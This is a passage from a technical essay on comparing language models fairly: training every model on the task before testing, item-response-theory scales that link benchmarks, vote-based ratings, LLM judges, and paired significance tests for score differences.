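5. If training hadn't improved a model, they used its original score.
6. They scored the chosen versions on the test set and ranked the models.

They then calculated Kendall's tau between the rankings for each of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Training raised the average from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement rose for 274 of the pairs. If there are no ties, two benchmarks agreed on average about the order of 76% of pairs of models before training and 88% after. NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, had agreed unusually little with the other benchmarks, but its average tau with them rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

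A single underlying factor also explained more of the variation between models' scores after the training, 86% compared with 70% before. Among Qwen models alone, the share rose from 74% to 93%. Models with more pretraining compute tended to score higher on this factor. Zhang and colleagues call what the trained scores measure "potential". They suggest that the smaller factors seen in ordinary scores may largely reflect how much practice each model had on particular tasks.

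### How much the agreement is worth

The ordinary scores in this comparison came from prompts without worked examples, which puts a model that doesn't know the format at a disadvantage. Adding five worked examples alone raised the average tau from 0.52 to 0.61, which is over a third of the improvement from training, for much less work.

The choice of benchmarks probably helped as well. Zhang and colleagues dropped five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models, mostly very small ones, gained nothing from the training. The 0.76 figure therefore applies to benchmarks on which this kind of training works.

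The wide range of model sizes, from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, matters more, because almost any sensible test will rank the large models above the tiny ones. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the average tau rose only from 0.19 to 0.28, so two benchmarks still disagreed about more than a third of the pairs. Among those with 9 to 10 billion, it rose from 0.15 to 0.43. People often have to choose between models of similar size, and training on the task first helps them much less than the headline result implies.

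Agreement between benchmarks doesn't show that a ranking is correct, either. Sorting the models by size would give the same order on every benchmark, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between 7-billion-parameter models. Training could also produce agreement by erasing real differences. Suppose a developer has spent a year making a model good at medicine, and a tester then trains every model on 50,000 medical questions. The rivals may catch up, which would make the medical ranking more like the others. A hospital that wanted to use one of the models without further training couldn't learn from that ranking which was best at medicine.

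Zhang and colleagues have one piece of evidence that the consistent ranking isn't just a product of the training. Before any task training, they measured how well each model predicted text from 2025, which was newer than any of the models. This measure ranked base models much as the benchmarks did after training, with an average tau of 0.78, but for models trained to follow instructions the average was only 0.51. The result for base models suggests that there were stable differences between them before the task training, though much of this may again be due to size, since larger models are usually better at both predicting text and the benchmarks.

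### Preparation without labelled answers

Many benchmarks no longer come with training data, and writing it can be expensive. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, replaced it with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Their method has two stages:

1. The model practises on one question with a known answer and earns a reward when it is right. This mainly teaches it the format.
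2. The model answers each test question 32 times. The most common answer counts as correct for the purpose of the reward, whether or not it really is, so this stage needs no answer key.

The first stage can be essential. When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained without it on a benchmark of hospital cases, the model eventually diagnosed appendicitis in 99.93% of its replies. Once nearly all the votes were for appendicitis, that answer always earned the reward.

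Using both stages changed some comparisons a great deal. Wang and Heckel compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, with variants that other researchers had trained to reason better. In the published scores, the variants led by 27 points on average. After every model received the same preparation, the average gap nearly disappeared, and the base model beat several of the variants. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a much stronger model's solutions and kept a consistent lead. That lead is a good sign for the method, because a method that made all models score the same couldn't be used to compare them.

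The drop from 27 points to almost nothing probably overstates the role of familiarity, though. Wang and Heckel took the scores before preparation from earlier papers but measured the later ones themselves, so prompts, marking and length limits may have changed too. In their comparison, the base version of a small Llama model rose from 0.6% to 40.5% on MATH-500 after preparation, while a tuned variant fell from 50.0% to 46.3%. Extra practice on the same questions shouldn't make a model worse, so some of that fall likely comes from the change in test conditions. The base version's 0.6% also looks more like a problem with answer format than with mathematical ability.

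Training a model on the test questions, even without the answers, could inflate its score by adapting it to those particular questions. To test for this, Wang and Heckel split MATH-500 in half, trained several models on one half and tested them on both. The scores on the two halves were almost the same, so the models had not just adapted to the questions they trained on.

The second stage rewards a model for giving its own most common answer, so after enough training a single attempt may do as well as a vote over many attempts. Some of the improvement may therefore be what voting alone would have given the untrained model. Comparing the trained model's score with a 32-way vote by the untrained model would show how much.

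In one trial with a small model, the method used 6.6 times as much compute as an ordinary test, compared with 32 times for training on labelled data. It doesn't suit tasks such as writing code, because it relies on a vote among matching answers and two correct programs rarely match.

### Whether training reveals an ability or creates it

Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, a tuned model is a new model, so its score is not the original model's. But they accept that success after very little tuning is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. Limited tuning could then replace a long search for the best prompt.

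The task training in these experiments was small compared with pretraining. Pythia 6.9B was pretrained on 300 billion tokens. Three passes over the 30 million tokens of multiple-choice data add 90 million tokens, or 0.03%, and three passes over the 200 million tokens of maths problems add 0.2%. The multiple-choice questions came from other benchmarks and can hardly have taught a model the law, history and medicine in MMLU, so training on them must mostly have revealed knowledge the model already had. The effect of the maths data is harder to judge, because 600,000 solved problems are enough to teach a student a lot of school mathematics, and perhaps a model too.

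Practising on multiple-choice questions makes a model better at answering them, not just more familiar with the format. As with tools, this skill counts as part of the capability only if the test is meant to measure it, which is not the case in a test of medical knowledge.

Harding and Sharadin suggest using the computation needed for tuning as a measure of how hard an ability is to elicit. If models A and B both reach 80%, A after 500 examples and B after 50,000, the ability was much closer to the surface in A. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues have data of roughly this kind. They tested older models at several points during the task training and estimated how much pretraining compute a model needed to beat guessing on MMLU:

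| Task examples so far | Pretraining compute needed to beat guessing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² operations |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ |

Smaller models needed more examples before they showed any ability. The table shows no sharp point at which revealing an ability turns into teaching it, so the measure gives a degree rather than a yes-or-no answer. It also depends on the training data and settings. Because a larger network uses more computation for each example, a tester who reports computation should also report the number of examples.

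### The same training can suit models unequally

Identical training can favour one model over another, just as identical prompts can. A learning rate that suits one model may be too low for another to learn anything and high enough to damage a third. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), an earlier version of the train-before-test study, used fixed settings for all models. The average tau rose from 0.51 to 0.74, almost as much as when the later version searched over learning rates. The search therefore made little difference to the overall pattern, but an average over 61 models can hide a large change for one or two of them.

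The later search was also slightly unequal. Models trained to follow instructions got six attempts at each benchmark, because the researchers tried three learning rates with the chat format and three without it. Base models got only three attempts because they usually have no chat format. The simplest remedy is to give them three more learning rates.

The choice of training data can matter more than the settings. Wang and Heckel trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on 1,000 examples from each of four public collections of reasoning problems. Its MATH-500 score was more than 16 points higher with the best collection than with the worst. With their own method, changing the one labelled example moved the score by less than a point. They ran this check on a single model, so it doesn't show whether another collection would change a ranking. The order would stay the same if every model's score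 moved by the same amount, but 16 points is a bigger gap than separates many competing models, and data written by one model might well suit its close relatives best.

### Models that testers cannot train

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some commercial providers don't easily allow outsiders to tune their models, and argue that this is the providers' fault. That doesn't help someone who has to compare a closed model with an open one today. Tuning only the open model would give it an unfair advantage, and tuning neither would leave the difference in how familiar they are with the task.

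The best substitute is probably to put worked examples in every model's prompt and accept any clear statement of the right answer. This prepares models less well than training, as the rise to 0.61 instead of 0.76 suggests, but it can be done with almost any model. A tester can also ask the same questions in two or three formats. If the closed model leads only when the choices have letters, familiarity with that format is a likely reason. When a provider sells tuning as a service, the tester can use it but may not know what the provider does with the data or how many settings it tries.

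### A fair way to train before testing

A procedure that avoids most of these problems would run as follows:

1. Choose the training data before seeing any scores, and use the same data for every model. If possible, use two collections from different sources and run everything with each.
2. Split the questions as for a prompt search, and remove training questions that closely resemble test questions.
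3. Score every model on the test set before training, with the same marking rules that will apply afterwards. Include a version with worked examples, to see how much of the gain is available without any training.
4. Give each model its own search over training settings, with the same number of attempts. Five learning rates and two lengths of training would make ten. If a model does best at the highest or lowest learning rate tried, extend the range for all of them.
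5. Choose the settings by validation score, then repeat the training two or three times from different random starts.
6. Score the resulting models on the test set, and on a second test of the same ability in a different format. Gains that appear only in the practised format are mostly familiarity.
7. Publish the scores before and after, the score at several points during training, the settings and the amount of computation.

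Training every model on the task takes a lot of work. Zhang and colleagues needed at least 4,392 training runs to cover 61 models, 24 benchmarks and three learning rates. They point out that testers can use fewer benchmarks if rankings carry over from one to another. But rankings of similarly sized models still differ between benchmarks, so testers can't safely use fewer when comparing those models.

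Scores before and after training measure different things, and a reader may need only one of them. Suppose training raises model A from 70% to 74% and model B from 50% to 80%. A is the better choice for someone who will use the model as it comes, and B for someone with training data and the means to use it. If B had reached only 74%, the same as A, the original 20-point gap would be poor evidence that A had more of the underlying ability. If A had kept a similar lead after training, the gap would be unlikely to come from differences in familiarity with the task, at least the kind of familiarity that the training supplied.

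## Comparing models that took different tests

All the methods so far require the models to have taken the same test, but in published results they often haven't. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected public scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks and found results for only 7.6% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. If one model scored 73% on an easy benchmark and another scored 50% on a hard one, you can't tell which model is better without an estimate of how much harder the second benchmark is.

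### One scale for models and tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index makes this estimate with a method based on item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. The theory gives every test-taker an ability and every question, or item, a difficulty. An S-shaped (logistic) curve then gives the chance of a correct answer. Epoch's index treats a whole benchmark as one item. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the formula:

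score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which controls how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Solving for capability gives

C = D + ln(p/(1 − p))/α

where p is the score as a fraction. Suppose that two tests both have a slope of 1, and that their difficulties are 0 and 1.5. Model A took only the first and scored 73%, so its capability is 0 + ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1.0. Model B took only the second and scored 50%, so its capability is 1.5. B is more capable on this scale despite its lower score.

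| | Test 1 (difficulty 0) | Test 2 (difficulty 1.5) | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 38%, predicted | 1.0 |
| Model B | 82%, predicted | 50% | 1.5 |
| Model L | 62% | 27% | 0.5 |

Test 2's difficulty of 1.5 is estimated from model L, which took both tests. L scored 62% on test 1, which implies a capability of about 0.5. It scored 27% on test 2, which is the expected score for a model of that capability on a test of difficulty 1.5. If the slope of test 2 were also unknown, the tester would need at least two models that took both tests.

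*Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 11* (2026) describes several ways to link exams. One is to give both exams to the same people, as in this example. Another is to give two different groups a shared set of anchor questions. The first method is easier with AI models than with students, because a model can take hundreds of tests without getting tired or remembering the last one.

Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The current index also includes uncertainty estimates. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, that have the same estimated difficulty but different slopes. A model needs about 35 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near its difficulty, while WeirdML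 is informative over a wider range.

The zero point and units of Epoch AI's index are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7 (90% interval 159.0 to 164.9) and Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8). These intervals mostly overlap, so the index barely distinguishes the two models.

Other versions of item response theory assume different curves. The simplest, the Rasch model, fixes every slope at 1. A more complex version adds a floor for guessing, which *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes is usually suitable for multiple-choice questions. With four options and a floor of 25%, a score of 50% is only a third of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

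### Whether one number describes a model

If a single number describes capability, a model that beats another on one benchmark should beat it on all of them. Ho and colleagues compared their formula's predicted scores with the real ones, and on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average. The estimated capabilities also tracked METR's time horizons closely. Some of this agreement comes from including very weak and very strong models, as with the single factor that Zhang and colleagues found after training models on the task.

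The errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly the same data whose author found a second dimension, strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, and called it "Claudiness".

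Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found two dimensions. The first is roughly general capability. The second has coding and long documents at one end and competition mathematics and web search at the other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is near the coding end and GPT-5.4 is near the mathematics end. They note that the second dimension may partly reflect how much each model was trained on particular kinds of task.

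Multidimensional versions of the theory give each model several abilities and each test a set of weights on those abilities. Suppose model A has an ability of 2 in coding and 0 in mathematics, and model B has 1 in both. On a test that weights coding at 0.8 and mathematics at 0.2, A's combined ability is 1.6 and B's is 1.0. With the weights swapped, A's is 0.4 and B's is still 1.0. The models' ranking therefore depends on the test, which a single ability per model can't represent.

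*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) fits a statistical model with four abilities, labelled fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question-answering. This model predicted scores left out of the fitting much better than a version with one ability did. Some of that improvement probably comes from the human test-takers in the data, who do very well on visual puzzles that are hard for AI models and badly on science questions that are easy for them.

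Estimating more dimensions also takes more data. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark had scores, and repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. To get a single result, the researchers had to add assumptions, including that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last. That seems reasonable for forecasting but awkward for comparing models, because a new model with few scores is rated partly on its predecessor's. No leading current model had taken the tests that mainly define the legacy ability, so the estimates of that ability for these models come largely from such assumptions.

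Researchers can estimate more specific abilities when they have results for individual questions. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) estimates 35 separate mathematical abilities and uses them to predict how models will do on new questions. Epoch AI takes a simpler approach and publishes separate indexes for domains such as mathematics and software engineering. According to Epoch, a model with a mathematics index of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model with a general index of 160.

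### Whether the links between tests hold

An error in a linking model's score can change the comparison between two other models. Suppose model L had practised on material like test 2 and scored 38% on it instead of 27%. The estimated difficulty of test 2 would fall from 1.5 to about 1.0, and B's estimated capability would fall by the same amount. B would tie with A, although neither model's score had changed. Having many linking models from different developers makes this less likely.

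Scores near 0% or 100% are a poor basis for linking benchmarks. With a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to a model's estimated capability, while a rise from 98% to 99% adds 0.7. A couple of errors in an answer key could therefore affect the estimate more than a real difference between models. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. Few models do well on new benchmarks at first, so Ho and colleagues think that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks.

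Developers can also bias the links by publishing only the results that make their models look good. Epoch tries to offset this with its own tests and independent leaderboards. The choice of benchmarks matters too. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in their index without adding information.

### Questions that are harder for one group of models

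The formula also assumes that a test is equally hard for every model of the same capability. This assumption fails for any question with differential item functioning, which means that test-takers of equal ability but from different groups have unequal chances of getting it right. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) explains that testers scrutinise such questions because they presumably measure something besides the intended ability.

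*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) looked for questions that function differently for different model families. It sorted models into ten bands by ability and compared families within each band. If Llama and Mixtral models in the same band have different odds of answering a question correctly, the question functions differently for the two families. With Llama as the baseline, the method flagged 42.9% of questions for Mixtral, 44.9% for Solar and 30.2% for Yi. The share of flagged questions was about 7 percentage points higher in STEM subjects than in others.

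These shares are large, but they don't mean that MMLU is biased against any of the families, because questions that favour Llama can cancel out questions that favour Mixtral. The estimates are also uncertain. As *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, researchers often have only tens or hundreds of models from which to estimate the properties of each question. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) checks its estimates by calculating the effects separately in two halves of the data and looking for questions that are among the most uneven fifth in both. About 4% of questions would meet that condition by chance alone.

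Differential functioning can mean that the test measures more than one ability. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) compared OpenAI and Anthropic models on a benchmark of harmful requests. The researchers found many differences when they matched models on a single refusal score, but most disappeared when they matched them on narrower scores, such as refusal in one domain of harm. In that case, reporting the narrower scores is better than deleting the questions that function differently.

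Translation can change questions too. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that, on average, 48.3% of the questions in MGSM, a set of school maths problems in many languages, functioned differently in translation than in English. For MMLU, the figure was 31.8%. Across both benchmarks, the typical change in difficulty was enough to move a model's chance of success by about 22 percentage points. A tester therefore can't link two tests through a translated question by assuming it is as hard as the original.

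These methods can't detect an advantage that applies to the whole test, because they match models by their performance on that same test. If training on multiple-choice questions made every question a little easier for one family of models, that family would appear to have more ability. Detecting the advantage requires a second test in another format or the same training for every model.

### Ratings from people's votes

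Tasks such as writing a letter have no answer key, so leaderboards like Arena rely on people's votes. A common way to turn the votes into ratings uses the same S-shaped curve, with the opponent's rating in place of the test's difficulty:

P(A beats B) = σ(rating of A − rating of B)

This method also links models that were never compared directly. If A beats L in 60% of votes, and L beats B in 60%, the odds are 1.5 to 1 each time. The formula multiplies them to get 2.25 to 1, so it predicts that A would beat B in 69% of votes. Like the index, it assumes that models differ along a single dimension, so it can't represent a case in which A usually beats L, L usually beats B, and B usually beats A.

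The ratings depend on what people ask. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model wins 90% of votes on one prompt and 60% on another, so it wins 75% overall if the prompts are equally common. If the first prompt made up a tenth of the total, the model would win 63%. The paper's method chooses prompts on which people are likely to have a clear preference, then reweights the votes to match the intended mix of prompts. It produced good rankings with about 7% to 22% of the full evaluation budget.

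Votes also reflect style. A voter who can't check a proof or a medical claim may have little else to judge by. Suppose two models give equally correct answers, but one wins 60% of votes because its answers are longer and neater. On the Elo scale used in chess, that is a lead of about 70 points. To estimate ratings with style held equal, a tester can add a term for differences in length or formatting to the rating formula. But it's not obvious how much of the effect of style to remove, since a longer answer may be better because it covers more.

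### Judging which transcript came from the stronger model

The October 2026 method in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* replaces the voters with a language model, which judges pairs of correct solutions. Turning its choices into capabilities takes four steps:

1. Use item response theory to estimate the capabilities of seven or eight older reference models on harder questions.
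2. Have the judge say which of two reference models' solutions came from the more capable model, showing each pair in both orders. Fit the slope k in the equation log-odds of winning = k × difference in capability.
3. Have the judge compare the new model's solutions with those of each reference model, and estimate the new model's capability as the reference model's capability plus the log-odds of winning divided by k.
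4. Average these estimates, giving more weight to benchmarks on which the judge was more consistent, and pull the result slightly towards the average reference model.

If k is 0.5 and the new model wins 73% of its comparisons with a reference model, the log-odds are 1.0 and the new model is 2.0 units more capable. The calibration in step 2 matters because a poor judge often picks the weaker model, which makes large differences in capability look small.

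For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the typical (root-mean-square) error was about 0.5 units. The method did best in coding, where the typical error for the eight early 2026 models was about 0.33, but those models' estimated coding capabilities only ranged from about 0.9 to 1.9. The method can therefore estimate a new model's capability roughly, but it can't reliably rank models with similar capabilities.

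In one example from the paper, GLM-5.2 and the much weaker GPT-OSS 20B both correctly answered a question in quantum physics. The judge preferred GLM-5.2's answer, whichever answer came first, because it derived the result instead of just recalling it. But the judge missed a mistake in the derivation, which gave the sum of two squares as 1 instead of 2. The judge did choose the stronger model, but a weaker model that had learned to write out long derivations might have won the same way.

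Such biases don't average out, and in some cases the predictions got worse as the judge saw more questions. The method underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Their longer answers explain only part of this, because hiding the reasoning from the judge removed only about half of the squared error. Hidden reasoning is a separate problem for commercial models. Removing the reasoning from coding transcripts more than tripled the squared error, although for all six commercial models in the test, the method still did better than assuming that they matched the average reference model.

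### Predicting scores that nobody has measured

If a few numbers largely determine a model's scores, a tester can predict missing results instead of measuring them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept the 84 models and 133 benchmarks with the most data, but more than three-quarters of the possible scores were still missing. Their method starts from the average score of each model and each benchmark, then adds a correction based on two dimensions. When they hid half of each model's known scores, the method predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points.

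They also looked for a small set of benchmarks that would predict the others. With five (GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1), the median error was 3.93 points. This figure somewhat understates the error, because it counts the five known scores as predictions with no error, and the researchers chose the five using the same data.

A harder test used 27 models and, for each one, trained the method only on models released earlier. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Here too, known scores counted as having no error. Some models had little more than 20 scores, so revealing ten would automatically make almost half of their errors zero.

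For comparisons, the order matters more than the exact score. The method's predictions for the hidden results put 83.8% of pairs of models in the correct order, and 92.1% of pairs whose true scores were at least five points apart. Such predictions can help a tester decide which benchmarks are worth running. But they are weak evidence that a particular model is unusually good or bad at something, because they are based on the assumption that it follows the same pattern as other models.

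### What a common scale can't repair

The index's formula has no term for test conditions, so it can't distinguish a more capable model from one tested under more favorable conditions. Suppose model A scored 73% with a plain prompt but would have scored 82% with a good scaffold. With the scaffold, its estimated capability would rise from 1.0 to 1.5, and it would tie with B. If only one of a model's many scores had such an advantage, that score might stand out as a poor fit, but if all of them did, the model would look more capable.

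Ho and colleagues ran Epoch's own tests with the same setup, but the scores they took from other sources generally came from different scaffolds. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* reports that Epoch uses each model's best score on each benchmark, which favours models that more people have tested in more ways. Zeng and Papailiopoulos face the same problem and say their method predicts the scores that public sources would report, not the results of a controlled test.

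A tester can reduce the problem by using only scores from one setup, but this leaves fewer links. The tester can also enter each combination of model and conditions as a separate test-taker, as the four-ability index does with different levels of reasoning effort. This keeps the differences visible but doesn't show how a model would have done under untested conditions.

A common scale also has the faults of the benchmarks behind it. Epoch says there is some evidence that developers of downloadable models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively, in which case the index would understate the lead of closed models. Two models that tie on the index are also not necessarily equally useful, as the 17-point gap on Epoch's own work showed. When both models are still available, giving them the same relevant test avoids the need for links. The scale is more useful for models that developers have withdrawn,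 and for trends over periods in which no single benchmark could distinguish among both the oldest models and the newest ones.

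## Deciding whether a difference is real and reporting how it was found

When two models take the same test, the gap between their scores still contains error from several sources:

- Another set of questions, just as good, would have given somewhat different scores.
- A model may answer the same question differently on a second run.
- The tester uses only a few of the many prompts and scaffolds that would have been reasonable.
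- The grader may mark some answers wrongly.

Which of these matter depends on the claim. The claim that model A is better than model B at school maths covers questions outside the test, so the choice of questions matters. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) mentions an exception, a driving test with published questions, where the aim is to answer those particular questions. For most claims, rerunning the same test is not enough, because a model whose answers never changed would still score differently on other questions.

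### Comparing models question by question

Suppose models A and B answer the same 500 questions with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 290 | 60 |
| A wrong | 40 | 110 |

A scores 70% and B scores 66%. On 400 questions they did equally well, so the evidence about which is better comes from the other 100, which split 60 to 40. Subtracting B's mark from A's on each question gives +1 sixty times, −1 forty times and 0 otherwise, with an average of 0.04. The standard error of that average is

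√((100/500 − 0.04²) / 500) ≈ 0.020, or 2.0 points.

A tester who had only the two scores, and treated them as coming from separate samples, would get a larger error:

√((0.70 × 0.30 + 0.66 × 0.34) / 500) ≈ 0.029, or 2.9 points.

The 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured difference, runs from 0.1 to 7.9 points for the paired calculation and from −1.8 to 9.8 for the unpaired one. Only the paired interval excludes zero, and even that evidence is borderline. If the models were equally good, each of the 100 questions would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would happen 5.7% of the time.

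The unpaired calculation allows for the possibility that one model got easier questions, which can't happen when both answer the same ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general relation:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the models' marks across questions, about 0.54 in the example. The more the models tend to get the same questions right and wrong, the more pairing helps. If A had solved 25 questions that B missed, and B had solved 5 that A missed, the scores would still be 70% and 66%, but the standard error would fall to 1.1 points and A's lead would be beyond reasonable doubt. Readers can't distinguish these cases if they see only the two scores with an error bar on each. Overlapping error bars also don't show that a difference is due to chance.

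If the question-level results are missing, Wang offers a rule of thumb, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models, that the standard error of the difference is usually close to the standard error of a single model's score. For model A above, this rule gives 2.0 points, the same as the paired calculation.

Averaging several runs per question reduces the error further. Wang estimates that, without pairing or averaging, two models that score about 50% on HumanEval's 164 questions must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this to about 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. The useful number of runs depends on how much the answers vary. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, two runs cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no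 number of runs cuts it by more than two-thirds. Abbas and colleagues estimate the useful number from a pilot in which a model answers 100 questions ten times each.

Setting the temperature to zero is a poor substitute for averaging over repeated runs. It makes answers more repeatable, but a question the model would otherwise get right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right. In another of Miller's examples, the total error of a single run stays the same, and averaging can no longer reduce it.

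### Questions that come in groups

These formulas assume that the questions are independent. A reading test often has many questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get several of them wrong. The DROP benchmark has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages. When Miller allowed for this with clustered standard errors, which treat the passage as the unit, the standard error of an Anthropic model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62.

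If all groups have m questions, grouping multiplies the standard error by roughly √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation within a group. Suppose the 500 questions above came in groups of five, and the differences between A and B had a correlation of 0.25 within groups. The standard error would grow from 2.0 to 2.8 points, and A's lead would no longer be significant. Repeated runs of the same question also form a group, so ten answers to each of 500 questions are not 5,000 independent results.

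### Why a non-significant difference does not show equality

Suppose the test had only 50 questions, and A alone solved 6 of them and B alone solved 4. The difference is again 4 points, but the standard error is 6.3, and the interval runs from about −8 to 16. The result is not significant, but it is still compatible with A being far better.

A tester who wants to show that two models are about equal needs an equivalence test. The tester chooses a margin, which is the largest difference that would not matter in practice, then calculates a 90% interval for the difference between the models and concludes that they are equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin. Liu and Han did this for scaffolds with a margin of 5 points. If two models differ on a fifth of 500 questions, the test cannot show equivalence within 3 points, because even a measured difference of zero would have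 an interval of ±3.3 points.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets its margins in advance and adds a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. If a method often finds differences between these samples, it is flawed. The test is worthwhile because one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models (*evalci*, 2026).

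The tester can also work out beforehand how many questions the comparison needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the usual 5% level, Miller's formula reduces to

n = 7.85 × v / δ²

where v is the variance of the question-by-question differences, about 0.2 in the example. Detecting a 4-point lead takes about 970 questions, and a 2-point lead about 3,900. With 500 questions, a tester would miss a true 4-point lead about half the time.

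### Comparing more than two models

Ten models make 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, a 5% threshold would still produce about two significant differences on average. Holm's method guards against this by using stricter thresholds for the p-values. A pair's p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good. The method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44 and so on, counting differences as significant until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The 60–40 split would fail by a wide margin. If only three comparisons matter for a decision, the tester can name them in advance and correct for three instead of 45.

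Leaderboards often give each model one error bar, but Wang shows that a single error bar per model can't work for every comparison. A 2-point gap may be enough to show a real difference between two models that succeed on nearly the same questions, while a third model that succeeds on a different set of questions may need a 5-point lead over either. A leaderboard can avoid the problem by publishing the paired difference and its error for each pair of models.

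### Error that more questions do not remove

The standard error of one model's lead over another, including the other sources of error, is roughly

√(q² + p²/V + g²/M)

where q is the error from questions and runs, p is how much the lead varies from prompt to prompt, g is how much it varies from grader to grader, and V and M are the numbers of prompts and graders. Suppose q is 2 points, p is 3, there is one prompt, and the grading is perfect. The standard error is 3.6 points, not 2. Ten times as many questions would lower it only to 3.1, but five prompts with the original questions would lower it to 2.4. The same reasoning applies to scaffolds. If the claim concerns one particular prompt, p drops out.

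The largest source of error varies from test to test. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three language models judge the safety of 141 answers from four other models. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, while prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. On MMLU, which has an answer key and needs no judge, the questions accounted for about 80% and the prompts for 2.7%. In the safety test, using three judges and three prompts would cost nine times as much as using one of each and would roughly halve the standard error. A design costing 120 times as much would reduce it by only another 5%.

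The 43.8% applies to the score itself and overstates the problem for comparisons. A judge's general strictness cancels out when models are compared, as a scaffold's average effect does. The comparison is distorted only if the judge is stricter with one model than with another.

### When the grader favours one model

Suppose models A and B both answer 60% of questions correctly, and the grader accepts 95% of correct answers from each. It also accepts 5% of A's wrong answers and 25% of B's, perhaps because B's are written more fluently. A's score is 0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 5% = 59%, and B's is 0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 25% = 67%. B appears to lead by 8 points, and adding questions would make this false lead look more certain.

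Language models used as graders have weaknesses that could produce such a gap. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists sensitivity to the prompt and to the order of the answers, and warns of bias when a judge is more accurate on some parts of a test than on others. Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, cite evidence that judges also favour longer answers and their own output. They advise using a judge from a different model family when comparing vendors, though they acknowledge that one of their own tests does not do this. Judges can also be inconsistent, and one that they used changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items at a temperature of zero.

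Blind human checks can reveal favouritism:

1. Draw the same number of answers at random from each model.
2. Remove the models' names and any phrases that identify them, and shuffle the answers.
3. Have two people grade each answer independently, without seeing the model grader's verdict, and settle their disagreements.
4. For each model separately, calculate the share of correct answers that the grader accepted (c) and the share of wrong answers that it accepted (w).

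The tester can then estimate each model's true score as (accepted share − w)/(c − w). For A this is (0.59 − 0.05)/0.90 = 60%, and for B it is (0.67 − 0.25)/0.70 = 60%, so B's false lead disappears. The estimates of c and w also have errors, which widen the final interval.

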